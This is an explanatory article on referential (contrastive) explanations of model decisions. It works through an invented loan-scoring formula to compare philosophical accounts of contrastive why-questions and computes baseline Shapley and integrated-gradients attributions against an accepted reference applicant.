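# Referential explanations: explaining a model's decision by comparison with a reference input

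## What it means to explain a decision relative to a reference

A referential explanation accounts for a model's result on one input by comparing that input with a second one, the reference. It divides the difference between the two results among the differences between the two inputs. In the standard example, a bank's model leads to refusal for one loan applicant and would have led to approval for another. The explanation divides the difference between their scores among the ways the applicants differ, such as income or debt. US law entitles refused applicants to reasons, so lenders have a practical interest in the method. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) at the bank Wells Fargo describe comparing an applicant with one the model would approve as a common approach.

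### Features, scores and thresholds

These models are functions that take a list of numbers describing an applicant, the features, and compute a single number, the score. Lenders fit the function to records of earlier customers, some of whom repaid and some of whom defaulted. In Nair and colleagues' setting, the score is an estimated probability of default, and the lender approves anyone at or below a threshold. Other lenders use a points scale on which higher is better, and they approve applicants who score at or above the threshold.

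Each bank sets its own thresholds, or cut-off scores, based on how much risk it is willing to take, according to the FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), a handbook from the US agency that insures bank deposits. Two banks could therefore compute the same score with the same model and reach opposite decisions. A referential explanation divides a difference between scores, and the threshold matters only because it determines who counts as accepted.

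Probabilities are awkward to add up because they cannot go below 0 or above 1. A change in income that moves a middling probability a good deal will hardly move one already near 0 or 1. Many default models therefore add up the contributions of their inputs in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which has no upper or lower limit. In Nair and colleagues' illustrative case, the reference has a default probability of 0.016 and two declined applicants have 0.294 and 0.858; the corresponding log-odds are −4.117, −0.876 and 1.797. The step from the first declined applicant to the second is about twice the step from the reference to the first when measured in probability, but it is the smaller step when measured in log-odds. So whoever explains a decision has to state whether the explanation divides up a difference in probability or in log-odds. Nair and colleagues prefer log-odds because the fitted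 model is usually simpler on that scale, though their method also works on probabilities.

### An invented applicant

A small model, made up for the purpose and belonging to no lender, is enough to show the problem. It computes

Score = 580 + 2I − 2D − M×D

where I is yearly income in thousands, D is the percentage of that income spent on debt, and M is the number of missed payments. Approval needs 600 points. In the last term the model multiplies two features, so that a missed payment costs 40 points to someone who spends 40 percent of their income on debt and only 30 points to someone who spends 30 percent.

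| | Income (I) | Debt percentage (D) | Missed payments (M) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined applicant | 40 | 40 | 2 | 500 |
| Accepted reference A | 45 | 30 | 0 | 610 |
| Difference | 5 | 10 | 2 | 110 |

The declined applicant's score is 580 + 80 − 80 − 80 = 500, and that of reference A is 580 + 90 − 60 − 0 = 610. The task is to explain the 110 points between them by the three differences in the table. (The applicant falls only 100 points short of approval. The other 10 are there because A clears the threshold with a little to spare, and a comparison with A has to account for those as well.)

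An answer to the task is a set of attributions, one number for each feature, measuring how much that feature contributed to the result. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the attribution of a prediction "relative to a baseline input", their term for the reference. They also require the attributions to add up to the difference between the two outputs, which they call completeness. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, impose the same condition under the name "summation-to-delta". In our example, the points lost through income, debt and missed payments must add up to 110.

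### Why subtraction is not enough

Without the product M×D, the task would be trivial. For a model that only multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) gives the rule that a feature's contribution is its distance from the reference times the model's sensitivity to that feature. The applicant earns 5 thousand less than A and each thousand is worth 2 points, so income accounts for 10 points. The plain debt term, −2D, accounts for 20 by the same rule. Nair and colleagues point out that the rule still works when each feature enters through its own curve and the model only adds the curves. A feature's contribution is then its curve's value at the applicant minus the curve's value at the reference.

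The remaining 80 points all come from the product of debt and missed payments, which is 2 × 40 = 80 for the declined applicant and 0 × 30 = 0 for A. We can't attribute them to either feature alone. The obvious approach is to change one feature at a time and see how much the score changes. We can either give the declined applicant one of A's values or give A one of the declined applicant's.

| Feature changed alone | Points gained by the declined applicant | Points lost by reference A |
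|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 10 |
| Debt percentage | 40 | 20 |
| Missed payments | 80 | 60 |
| Sum | 130 | 90 |

Each entry correctly gives the effect of a single change, but neither column adds up to the 110 points. The left column's total is 20 too high, and the right column's is 20 too low. This difference of 20 is the applicant's 2 extra missed payments multiplied by the 10 extra percentage points of debt, and it arises only because the two applicants differ in both respects.

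Changing the features one after another, and keeping each change, gives the right total, but the split between features depends on the order. If we start from A and add the missed payments first, they lower the score by 60 points, and the higher debt then lowers it by 40. If we add the debt first, it lowers the score by 20, and the missed payments then lower it by 80. Income lowers it by 10 in any order, so the total is always 110. Nothing in the applicant's file determines the order, and both splits satisfy completeness, so we need a further rule. The most widely used one averages over the orders. Even without such a rule, we can conclude that missed payments account for more than half of the total, since they contribute at least 60 of the 110 points in every order.

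### Absolute and relative statements

Suppose the bank tells the applicant, "Missed payments lowered your score." This is an absolute attribution because it doesn't say what the applicant is compared with. A relative attribution would include the reference, as in "Most of the gap between your score and this accepted applicant's score comes from missed payments."

The applicant's income of 40 thousand, at 2 points a thousand, adds 80 points to the score, so the bank could truthfully write that income raised the score by 80. Compared with A, the same income lowered the score by 10. Both statements are arithmetically correct, but they have opposite signs because the first tacitly compares the applicant with somebody who earns nothing. Shrikumar and colleagues found that a common technique for neural networks, which multiplies each input value by the model's sensitivity to it, also has an implicit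 reference, in which every input is zero. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, argue that every additive attribution requires a reference, so one presented as absolute is relative to a reference that has been left unstated.

A missing reference is easy to overlook in ordinary examples. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives the example of a denied loan where the applicant's income was the most important feature and credit card debt "did not contribute" to the prediction. If the model doesn't use card debt, the claim about debt holds for any reference. If the model does use it, the claim may hold only for a reference applicant with the same card debt and fail for one who owes less. The applicant cannot tell which is meant.

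Leaving the reference out of an explanation sometimes does little harm. Sundararajan and colleagues note that when the model's output at the reference is close to zero, the difference between the two outputs is nearly the whole output, so the attributions can be read as dividing up the prediction itself. An all-black image often serves as such a reference for object-recognition models. Credit scoring has no comparable reference. In the invented model, an applicant with zeros for all three features would score 580, so most of any score would not be attributed to any feature, and a person with no income is hardly a neutral case. *Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending* (2018) reports that attributions were sensitive to the choice of reference and that credit lending has no obvious one.

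A second argument for the relative form comes from what people want to know when they ask why. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, gives the example of an algorithm that labels a picture as a crow. A full attribution would point to the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. Most of that is useless to somebody who asks why the answer was not a magpie, since magpies have beaks and feathers too. A good reply would mention the magpie's white colouring. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, apply the same idea to lending. Their model gave a rejected loan application a default score of 0.28. They recommend asking why it scored 0.28 relative to the accepted applications, rather than simply why it scored 0.28. With this comparison, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio all received noticeable attributions, though they had looked irrelevant when the application was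 compared with the whole pool.

However, a relative explanation leaves out whatever the two inputs share. This is useful in the crow example, where the questioner already knows that both birds have beaks. But if a declined applicant and an accepted one both lost many points for a short credit history, the comparison will give credit history no share of the gap, and the declined applicant may conclude that it does not matter. The explanation also depends on the choice of reference. Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021), in *Do not explain without context*, show cases where a small change in the reference data reversed an explanation's conclusion, and they consider the influence of that data a blind spot in model auditing. Naming the reference lets the reader see this dependence but does not remove it.

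### Names in use

This kind of explanation has no settled name, and "referential explanation" is best read as a description. Miller, and later Merrick and Taly, use the term "contrastive explanation", which comes from philosophy and psychology, and *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) likewise treats attributions as contrastive statements. "Contrastive" covers both comparisons with a result that never occurred and comparisons with a result that did occur for somebody else. Miller uses the narrower term "congruent" for questions about two actual cases, such as why one applicant was declined and another accepted.

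Machine learning researchers have tended to name the method after the second input. Sundararajan and colleagues call this input the "baseline", and Shrikumar and colleagues use the term "difference-from-reference". *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) puts both methods in a "reference-based" group, whose members aim to decompose the difference between the output at the input and the output at a chosen reference. Merrick and Taly call the calculation against one particular reference a "single-reference game", borrowing the word "game" from game theory. "Baseline" and "reference" mean the same thing in these papers.

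A "reference frame" is not quite the same as a reference input. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025), which concerns the highlighted images that show where a classifier found its evidence, uses the term for the alternative that an explanation considers, typically another label the model might have chosen. It classifies the method of Sundararajan and colleagues as "pointwise", meaning that it considers no alternative, even though the method requires a baseline. This is consistent because the baseline is an input rather than an alternative label.

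### The steps of the work

The person preparing such an explanation first works out which comparison the question calls for and picks a reference to match. A calculation then divides the difference in scores among the features. Next, someone has to put the numbers into sentences that an applicant can follow, and someone has to check that neither the numbers nor the sentences mislead. Merrick and Taly summarize most of this process as "formulate, approximate, explain". They approximate because the exact calculation has to cover every combination of features, and the number of combinations doubles with each feature added. Three features give 8 combinations, and twenty give more than a million.

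## Working out which comparison the question asks for

An applicant who asks a bank "Why did you turn me down?" does not say what to compare the refusal with. Philosophers of science have argued since about 1980 that such a question still contains a contrast, and that the right answer depends on which one. If they are right, the bank has to work out which contrast the applicant means before it calculates anything, because even an accurate calculation could otherwise answer a different question.

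### Contrasts in why-questions

The stock example concerns Willie Sutton, an American bank robber of the 1920s and 1930s. When somebody asked him why he robbed banks, he supposedly replied that that was where the money was. Miller, who reviews the philosophical literature, takes the story from Alan Garfinkel's *Forms of Explanation* (1981). Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, while the questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything at all. The same words can ask either. On Garfinkel's view, an explanation therefore explains a state of affairs together with a set of alternatives to it, and a reply that suits one set may be useless for another. (According to the blog post *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena*, the anecdote is apocryphal, which does not affect the argument.)

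Bas van Fraassen reached a similar view at about the same time in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He analysed a why-question into a topic (the fact to explain), a contrast class of alternatives, and a relation that determines which answers are relevant. The asker assumes that the topic is true and the alternatives are false. For the loan, the topic is the refusal and the obvious alternative is approval. If the invented bank also offers a smaller loan to anyone with at least 540 points, that loan is another alternative. The declined applicant, with 500, is 100 points short of the full loan and 40 short of the smaller one. Cutting the debt percentage from 40 to 30 would have secured the smaller loan but not the full one. So "your debts are too high" fully explains why the applicant was refused rather than given the smaller loan, but only partly explains why they were refused rather than given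 the full one.

Germund Hesslow, writing in the 1980s, proposed that the contrast itself settles which causes are relevant. If a barn burns down, most people are content to hear that somebody dropped a lit cigarette in the hay. The fire also needed oxygen, but every barn has oxygen, and most of them never burn. In Miller's statement of the theory, there is an object (this barn), a property (catching fire) and a reference class (other barns). A cause adequately explains why the object has the property if it meets two conditions:

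1. If the members of the reference class had had the cause, they would have had the property too.
2. If the object had lacked the cause, it would not have had the property.

Oxygen fails condition 1, and the cigarette meets both conditions. For the loan, we can take the declined applicant as the object, refusal as the property, and accepted applicant A as the only member of the reference class. To test a possible cause, we then give A the declined applicant's value and give A's value to the declined applicant.

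| Candidate cause | A's score with it | Declined applicant's score without it | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of 40 thousand | 600, approved | 510, declined | Neither |
| Debt percentage of 40 | 590, declined | 540, declined | 1 only |
| Two missed payments | 550, declined | 580, declined | 1 only |
| Debt and missed payments together | 510, declined | 600, approved | Both |

Debt and missed payments together explain the refusal, though neither does alone. Income accounts for 10 of the 110 points between the applicants, but it doesn't help explain the refusal because A clears the threshold by exactly that amount. A bank that explains the difference in scores may therefore name different features from a bank that explains the difference in decisions, even when both compare the same two applicants.

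### Lewis and Lipton on what made the difference

In 1986, David Lewis gave a shorter account, in which we explain why one thing happened rather than another by citing an event in the history of the first that would not have been in the history of the second, had the second happened instead. Lewis visited Monash University in Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, because Monash invited him. His wish to be among good friends was also a cause of the trip, but it does not explain the choice, because he had good friends in Oxford as well.

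In *Making a Difference*, Lipton objects that this account counts too many causes as explanations when the comparison is between two separate cases. If Smith and Jones both had syphilis but only Smith developed paresis, which results from untreated syphilis, then Smith's syphilis cannot explain why he rather than Jones has paresis. Yet it passes Lewis's test, because it caused Smith's paresis and would not have caused Jones's, which would have come from Jones's own syphilis.

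The same problem can arise with a loan. Let reference B be an accepted applicant with an income of 50 thousand, a debt percentage of 20 and two missed payments, which gives 580 + 100 − 40 − 40 = 600 points. The declined applicant also missed two payments, and these helped to cause the refusal. If B had been refused, B's own record would have been the cause, not the other applicant's missed payments. Lewis's test would therefore allow the bank to tell the declined applicant that B got the loan and they did not because of their missed payments, which is absurd because B missed just as many.

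Under Lipton's Difference Condition, an explanation of why P rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the case where Q did not happen. Syphilis is in both medical histories, so it doesn't explain the contrast. The missed payments likewise don't explain the contrast with B, where the whole gap of 100 points comes from income (20) and debt (80). They are a large part of the explanation when the comparison is with A, who has missed none.

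Lipton models the condition on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator looks for a cause by comparing a case where something happened with a similar case where it did not. He uses a famine in India to show that the relevant cause depends on the choice of second case. Drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, but not why it came to India rather than to other countries with the same drought. The explanation for that may be that the government had kept no food reserves.

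He also offers a reason why people bring in a second case. Somebody who asks why Smith rather than Jones fell ill usually wants to know about Smith. Ideally, they would compare Smith with himself in a world where he stayed healthy, but nobody can observe that world, so they use Jones instead. The comparison with Jones also makes the question more definite. "If Smith had stayed healthy, what would have been different beforehand?" has too many possible answers. Comparing him with Jones holds fixed whatever the two men have in common, including similarities the questioner doesn't know about.

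In the loan model, the question "If the bank had approved the applicant, what would have been different about the file?" has several answers. An income of 90 thousand would have been enough, and so would a debt percentage of 15, or one of 30 with no missed payments. The question gives no reason to prefer one of these over the others. Choosing B as the comparison narrows the answers, because the two missed payments then stay as they are and only income and debt may vary.

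Lipton acknowledges that two real cases seldom differ in only one cause, and that a fuller theory would have to deal with several differences, some of which may work against each other. Two loan files, for example, nearly always differ in several features. A bank can use the Difference Condition to work out which of them are eligible for mention, but not how much each one counts.

### Four questions about one refusal

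Questions that look alike can involve different comparisons. Khalifa points out that explaining why Jane rather than John did well in chemistry is very different from explaining why Jane did well in chemistry rather than in biology. Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber classified these differences in 2002. Besides questions about a plain fact, they distinguish contrasts between two properties of one object (P-contrast), between two objects (O-contrast) and between one object at two times (T-contrast). As an example of a T-contrast, suppose the same person applied last year with an income of 50 thousand, a debt percentage of 40 and no missed payments, and was approved with exactly 600 points.

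| Type | Question | Answer in the invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fact | Why did the bank decline this applicant? | 580 points to start with, plus 80 for income, minus 80 for debt and 80 for debt multiplied by missed payments, make 500, and approval needs 600 |
| P-contrast | Why did it decline rather than approve? | The file was 100 points short; a debt percentage of 30 and no missed payments would have made them up, and so would an income of 90 thousand |
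| O-contrast | Why did it decline this applicant but approve A? | This applicant earns 5 thousand less, spends 10 percentage points more on debt and has missed two more payments |
| T-contrast | Why did it decline now but approve last year? | Income has fallen by 10 thousand and two payments have been missed |

All four answers are true, and each is different. The answer about A includes debt, but the answer about last year doesn't, because debt has stayed at 40 percent. The comparison with A has to include income, while the answer about what would have led to approval can leave it out.

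Following the philosopher Petri Ylikoski, Miller reduces the contrasts to two kinds. A counterfactual question, "Why P rather than Q?", compares the actual result with a foil, a result that did not occur for this input. A bi-factual question, "Why P here but Q there?", compares it with a surrogate, a result that did occur for another input. (Miller called these questions "congruent" in an earlier version of his paper.) A P-contrast has a foil, while O-contrasts and T-contrasts have surrogates. Comparing a declined applicant with an accepted one, A, answers a question with a surrogate, because the bank really did approve A. If A is a constructed applicant instead, the approval is one that the model would give, but the comparison is still between two complete files.

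The distinction matters because an applicant can ask one kind of question and receive an answer to the other. The question "What would I have needed?" has a foil and calls for the counterfactual explanations that a later section describes. A comparison with A answers it badly because it would suggest that the applicant needed 5 thousand more in income than was necessary.

Miller defines both kinds precisely with structural causal models, which are sets of variables linked by equations that show how each variable depends on others. His answer to a contrastive question always pairs part of the cause of one result with the corresponding part of the cause of the other. The two parts must have no values in common, which is a formal version of Lipton's condition, and the pair must include as many variables as that allows. A question about a foil requires finding a hypothetical situation in which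 the foil would have occurred, whereas with a surrogate the second situation already exists and only has to be compared with the first.

Miller's worked example is a program that tells small animals apart by five features. A bee and a fly both have six legs, five eyes and compound eyes, so these features can't explain why the program labelled one picture "bee" and another "fly". The explanation is that the bee has a stinger and four wings, while the fly has no stinger and two wings. Miller notes that these differences cause the program's label but don't make the animal a bee, which depends on its genes. Similarly, missed payments cause a low score in a credit model, whatever actually causes people to default.

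Miller adds that an explanation has to supply something the person asking did not already know. Declined applicants mostly know their own income and debts, but not the reference's file or how the model treats the features. Miller's most general definition allows for this by letting an explanation include a statement about the model as well as values of variables. The definition also covers changes to the model. If the bank refitted its model between last year and this year, an applicant with an identical file could receive a different decision, and the only difference to cite would be in the model's equations.

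In the version of the paper published in 2021, Miller wrote that he knew of no research on explaining AI systems that dealt with surrogates, but Merrick and Taly had already used them when they compared a rejected loan application with accepted ones. He was right that there is demand for such comparisons. In a study he cites, some intensive-care clinicians wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but possibly different diagnoses.

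### The case for comparison

The argument for explaining a refusal by comparison can now be put in steps:

1. People who ask why something happened usually expected something else.
2. They are puzzled by whatever made the actual result differ from the expected one, and not by causes that the two would have shared.
3. An explanation should address the puzzle and leave out the rest.
4. A comparison with an accepted applicant picks out what made the difference and omits the shared causes.
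5. So an explanation of a refusal should compare the applicant with an accepted one.

Step 1 has the best support. Miller surveyed more than 250 papers from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and the finding he considers perhaps the most important is that everyday explanations are contrastive. Loan applicants generally hope to be approved, so approval is a natural guess at what they expected. The argument does not depend on the stronger claim that every explanation has a contrast.

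Step 3 rests on the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation, which Miller invokes. Under these rules, a speaker should say as much as the listener needs, no more, and keep to what is relevant. Lipton gives a more practical reason. If a car is belching black smoke, a complete list of the causes of the smoke doesn't help its owner much, because many of them also make the car run, and removing one might stop the engine. The owner needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

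Step 2 is weaker for loans than for Miller's birds. Someone who asks why the crow is not a magpie already knows that it is a bird. A declined applicant has not seen inside the model, so they don't know which causes they share with accepted applicants and can't set those causes aside. Some of the shared causes may also be lowering the applicant's score in ways they could fix.

Step 4 is attractive because it offers a shorter answer, but how much shorter also depends on the example. The bee and the fly differ in two features out of five. The declined applicant and A differ in three out of three, so the comparison omits nothing. Real applicants will rarely have exactly the same income or debt, so a rule that drops only identical values will drop very little from the explanation of a model with dozens of features. The philosophical case gives a good reason to compare, but to make the answer short,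 the bank also has to measure the differences and leave out the small ones, which requires the attributions.

Step 4 also assumes that the accepted applicant is a fair stand-in for the declined applicant with a better result, which is Lipton's point about Jones and Smith. This assumption holds only to the extent that the two applicants are alike in other respects, which depends on the choice of reference.

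### Does "rather than" add anything?

Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that a contrastive question is an ordinary question about a conjunction. "Why P rather than Q?" presupposes that P is true and Q is not, so in his view it means only "Why P and not Q?" If he was right, a complete explanation of the refusal would already answer every contrastive question about it, and the comparison would affect only how the explanation is presented.

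Lipton replied that explaining "P and not Q" takes more than explaining "P rather than Q", since it requires separate explanations of P and of not-Q. Someone can explain why P rather than Q without being able to explain why P, so these are different questions. In Miller's animal example, someone who knows only how many wings the program counted can't explain why it answered "bee", because that answer also depended on legs, eyes and a stinger. But they can explain why it answered "bee" rather than "fly", because the animal has four wings, not two.

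On a view like Temple's, one might explain a contrast by first explaining what happened and then noting that it ruled out the alternative. This is at least possible for "declined rather than approved", because the bank cannot do both to one applicant. It makes no sense when the comparison is with a surrogate, as in "declined this applicant but approved A", because the refusal did not bring about A's approval and the bank could have approved both.

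Miller partly supports Temple by proving that, within his model, a question with a foil is equivalent to a plain question asked on the assumption that exactly one of the two results had to occur. The question can therefore be put in a non-contrastive form, though not as the conjunction Temple had in mind, and the contrast returns as an assumption. A bank still has to know which alternatives the applicant is assuming before it can tell which causes to cite.

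### References inside absolute attributions

There is also a technical objection to giving applicants absolute attributions and letting them make their own comparisons, and it doesn't depend on what people mean by "why".

Crediting 80 points to the declined applicant's income implicitly compares the applicant with someone who earns nothing. In a linear model, attributions computed as weight times value always use an input of zeros as their reference, even if nobody chose it. They add up to the model's output for the actual input minus its output for that reference.

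Even a list of the terms in the bank's own formula is a comparison, because the terms change when the formula is rewritten. Analysts often standardize a feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. Suppose the average income is 50 thousand and the standard deviation is 20 thousand. The applicant's standardized income is (40 − 50)/20 = −0.5, its weight becomes 40, and the product is −20. Every applicant still gets the same score, because the constant rises by 100. Yet income, which raised this applicant's score by 80, now lowers it by 20. Since the applicant and the scores stayed the same, that number cannot be an absolute fact about either. It changed because the reference changed from a person with no income to a person with an average one.

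Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, agree with Sarpong and Commey that any division of a prediction into contributions has a reference. They distinguish methods that let the user choose the reference from methods that fix it implicitly. Multiplying each input by the model's sensitivity to it is an implicit method whose reference is the all-zero input. Standardizing the data turns that reference into the average input. In the weather-like system they study, the all-zero state never occurs, just as no real applicant has zero for every input.

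Another implicit method, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the prediction back through the network and gives each neuron a share at every layer. The rule for sharing sets a separate reference for each neuron, so the reference is harder to see and there is no single reference input to inspect. One common rule ignores everything that lowered a neuron's value, which leaves opposing evidence out of the explanation. Higgs and colleagues conclude that choosing a rule means choosing a reference, and that people easily overlook this choice.

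They measured how much the hidden reference matters using a network trained to forecast the Lorenz system, a set of three equations that meteorologists use as a standard example of chaos. Multiplying input by sensitivity gave attributions that correlated at 0.95 with those from two of the propagation rules, but at only 0.68 with those from the rule that ignores opposing evidence. Methods with an explicit reference formed a separate group. A system of three variables is much simpler than a credit model, and they call it a best case, so the sizes of these correlations may not carry over, although the algebra behind the hidden reference does.

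An absolute attribution of this kind answers some comparative question, but it doesn't follow that an accepted applicant is the right comparison. If the reader cares about the comparison with zero or the average, the implicit reference is enough, provided the explanation names it.

### Questions that need no comparison

Some refusals don't depend on the score. Suppose that the bank refuses every applicant under 18, whatever their finances. Comparing a 17-year-old with A would reveal differences in income, debt and missed payments, but none of them would have affected the decision. Miller argues that when the foil, the alternative outcome, could not have occurred, the explanation should say so rather than look for a difference. The bank should therefore cite the age rule and leave out the comparison.

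An auditor who wants a list of everything the model uses doesn't need a reference either, and could be misled by one. The comparison with B gives missed payments no share at all, although they are part of the formula and cost the declined applicant 80 points. The auditor should read the formula or, if it is too complicated to read, test each feature over many inputs. (An auditor who suspects discrimination is in a different position. Whether the same file with another postcode would have scored higher is a contrastive question.)

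Other people want to confirm that the result had to come out as it did. Lipton accepts this as a legitimate aim and says it favours explanations from which the result can be deduced. When a developer checks a disputed score, comparing the applicant with a second one would not make the check more reliable, because the formula, the applicant's values and the threshold are enough to derive the score of 500 and the refusal.

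Finally, a question about sensitivity needs no reference input. Higgs and colleagues exempt it because it asks how the output responds to a small change in an input, so there is no difference between two outputs to divide. At the declined applicant's present values, another thousand of income raises the score by 2 points, another percentage point of debt lowers it by 4, and another missed payment lowers it by 40. These figures are useful to someone who wants to know how the model behaves near their own file, but they don't explain the 500 points, and they don't add up to the gap between the applicant's score and anyone else's.

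## Dividing the difference between two inputs among the features

Suppose the bank chooses accepted applicant A as the reference. It must then divide the 110-point difference between A and the declined applicant among income, debt and missed payments. As the first section showed, subtraction gives income's share, which is 10 points, but not the shares of debt and missed payments, because the formula multiplies those two together. Changing each feature on its own either misses the 20 points that debt and missed payments produce together or counts them twice. If the bank instead changes the features in sequence, the split depends on the order.

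Let x be the input being explained, x′ the reference and f the model. The amount to divide is f(x) − f(x′) = 500 − 610 = −110. A negative attribution means the feature lowered the applicant's score relative to A.

### Averaging over all the orders

The most widely used rule replaces the reference's values with the applicant's one at a time, records how much the score changes at each step, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders. Lloyd Shapley proposed this kind of average in 1953 to divide the earnings of a cooperative game among its players. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) gave the name "Baseline Shapley" to the version in which an absent player is a feature set to its reference value.

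For any set S of features, let v(S) be the score of a hybrid input, which takes the applicant's values for the features in S and A's values for the rest. With n features, the baseline Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, and the second is the change in score when i joins S. With three features there are six orders. A given feature comes first in two of them, in the middle in two (once after each of the others), and last in two. The weights are therefore 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set containing one other feature, and 1/3 for the set containing both. Nair and colleagues reach the same weights without any game theory, by drawing the hybrids as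 the corners of a cube and averaging over the six routes along its edges.

The whole calculation against A needs eight scores.

| Values taken from the declined applicant | Income | Debt percentage | Missed payments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference A) | 45 | 30 | 0 | 610 |
| Income | 40 | 30 | 0 | 600 |
| Debt | 45 | 40 | 0 | 590 |
| Missed payments | 45 | 30 | 2 | 550 |
| Income and debt | 40 | 40 | 0 | 580 |
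| Income and missed payments | 40 | 30 | 2 | 540 |
| Debt and missed payments | 45 | 40 | 2 | 510 |
| All three (declined applicant) | 40 | 40 | 2 | 500 |

Putting these into the formula gives the attributions:

- Income: 1/3 (600 − 610) + 1/6 (580 − 590) + 1/6 (540 − 550) + 1/3 (500 − 510) = −10
- Debt: 1/3 (590 − 610) + 1/6 (580 − 600) + 1/6 (510 − 550) + 1/3 (500 − 540) = −30
- Missed payments: 1/3 (550 − 610) + 1/6 (540 − 600) + 1/6 (510 − 590) + 1/3 (500 − 580) = −70

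Nair and colleagues also derive a shortcut for a product of two features. Each feature's share of the change in the product is its own difference multiplied by the average of the other feature's two values. The missed payments differ by 2 and the average debt percentage is 35, so missed payments get 70 points. The debt percentages differ by 10 and the average number of missed payments is 1, so debt gets 10 points from the product, plus another 20 from the plain debt term.

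### Properties of the baseline Shapley value

The attributions satisfy completeness because the steps add up to −110 in every order, so their averages across orders do too. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of an attribution.

A feature with the same value in both inputs gets zero, because replacing a value with an identical one can't change the score. Sarpong and Commey list this property as "missingness". The shared value can still affect the attributions of other features. Accepted applicant B from the previous section has two missed payments, as does the declined applicant, so missed payments get zero and debt gets −80. If neither had missed any payments, the same difference in debt would have lowered the score by only 40 points, so half of debt's attribution is due to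 the missed payments they share.

A feature that the model doesn't use also gets zero. Some calculations called Shapley values lack this property. A common alternative to baseline Shapley, the conditional calculation, defines v(S) as the average score of people in the data who share the explained person's values for the features in S. Sundararajan and Najmi show how this can go wrong using the model f = y², which doesn't use the other feature, x. In their data nearly every record has x = 1 and a y of 1 or 2, and the record to explain has x = 5 and y = 5. Its output of 25 is 22.5 above the average. Since x = 5 is enough to identify this record, x gets half of the 22.5 even though the model doesn't use it. They found the same fault with a model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features. The conditional calculation gave the seven unused features non-zero attributions,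 while baseline Shapley gave them zero. The conditional calculation could therefore make a bank seem to penalize people for their age even after it had removed age from its model.

Baseline Shapley attributions don't depend on the units either. In the previous section, standardizing income changed its absolute attribution from +80 to −20. Baseline Shapley gives −10 before and after, because standardizing transforms A's income in the same way as the applicant's. In the new units, the applicant's income is −0.5, A's is −0.25, and the weight is 40, so the attribution is 40 × (−0.5 − (−0.25)) = −10.

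### Integrated gradients

Baseline Shapley moves each feature from A's value to the applicant's in a single jump. In integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, all the features change together, in proportion, along the straight line from the reference to the input. At every point on the line we measure the gradient, which is the score's sensitivity to each feature. The formula is

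IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α is 0 at the reference and 1 at the input. The integral is simply the average sensitivity along the line, so the attribution is the feature's difference multiplied by that average.

In the loan model, a percentage point of debt costs 2 points at A, who has missed no payments, and 4 points at the declined applicant, who has missed two. It costs 3 on average, and a difference of 10 percentage points makes −30. A missed payment costs 30 points at A and 40 at the applicant, so the average is 35 and two of them make −70. Income gives −10 as before. These are exactly the baseline Shapley values. (The line passes through applicants with half a missed payment, who don't exist, but the formula gives them a score all the same.)

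Completeness holds here because adding up all the small changes along a path gives the total change, which is the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, a computer approximates this total with a finite number of steps. With 20 steps and the approximation that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, the loan attributions are −10, −30.5 and −70.5. They add up to −111, which differs from the actual change of −110 by one point. For deep networks, Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 percent of the actual change. They advise developers to check the sum and add steps if it is not close enough.

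*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) had already shown that the two calculations agree if and only if the model is the sum of an additive function and a multilinear one. An additive function has a separate curve for each feature. A multilinear function changes in a straight line with any one feature while the rest stay fixed. Our loan formula meets the condition for agreement, since doubling the debt doubles the effect of each missed payment. Squaring a feature inside a product would break the condition.

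Take f = x₁ × x₂², with (0, 0) as the reference and (1, 1) as the input. Baseline Shapley changes the features one at a time and averages the results over both orders. The output stays at 0 until both features have changed, so the last one to change gets the whole difference of 1. Each feature comes last in one of the two orders, so each gets 1/2. Integrated gradients averages the sensitivity to each feature along the straight line from the reference to the input, where both features equal α. The sensitivity to x₁ is x₂² = α², which averages 1/3, and the sensitivity to x₂ is 2x₁x₂ = 2α², which averages 2/3. Since each feature changes by 1, x₁ gets 1/3 and x₂ gets 2/3.

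Sundararajan and Najmi relate Shapley values to integrated gradients by splitting the change in each feature into m equal parts and applying the Shapley formula with every part as a separate player. For a smooth model, the result approaches integrated gradients as m grows. In the example, x₁ gets 1/2 with one part, 5/12 with two, 0.35 with ten and 1/3 in the limit. The two methods give different results because the Shapley formula changes each feature all at once, while integrated gradients changes it gradually.

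### Choosing between them

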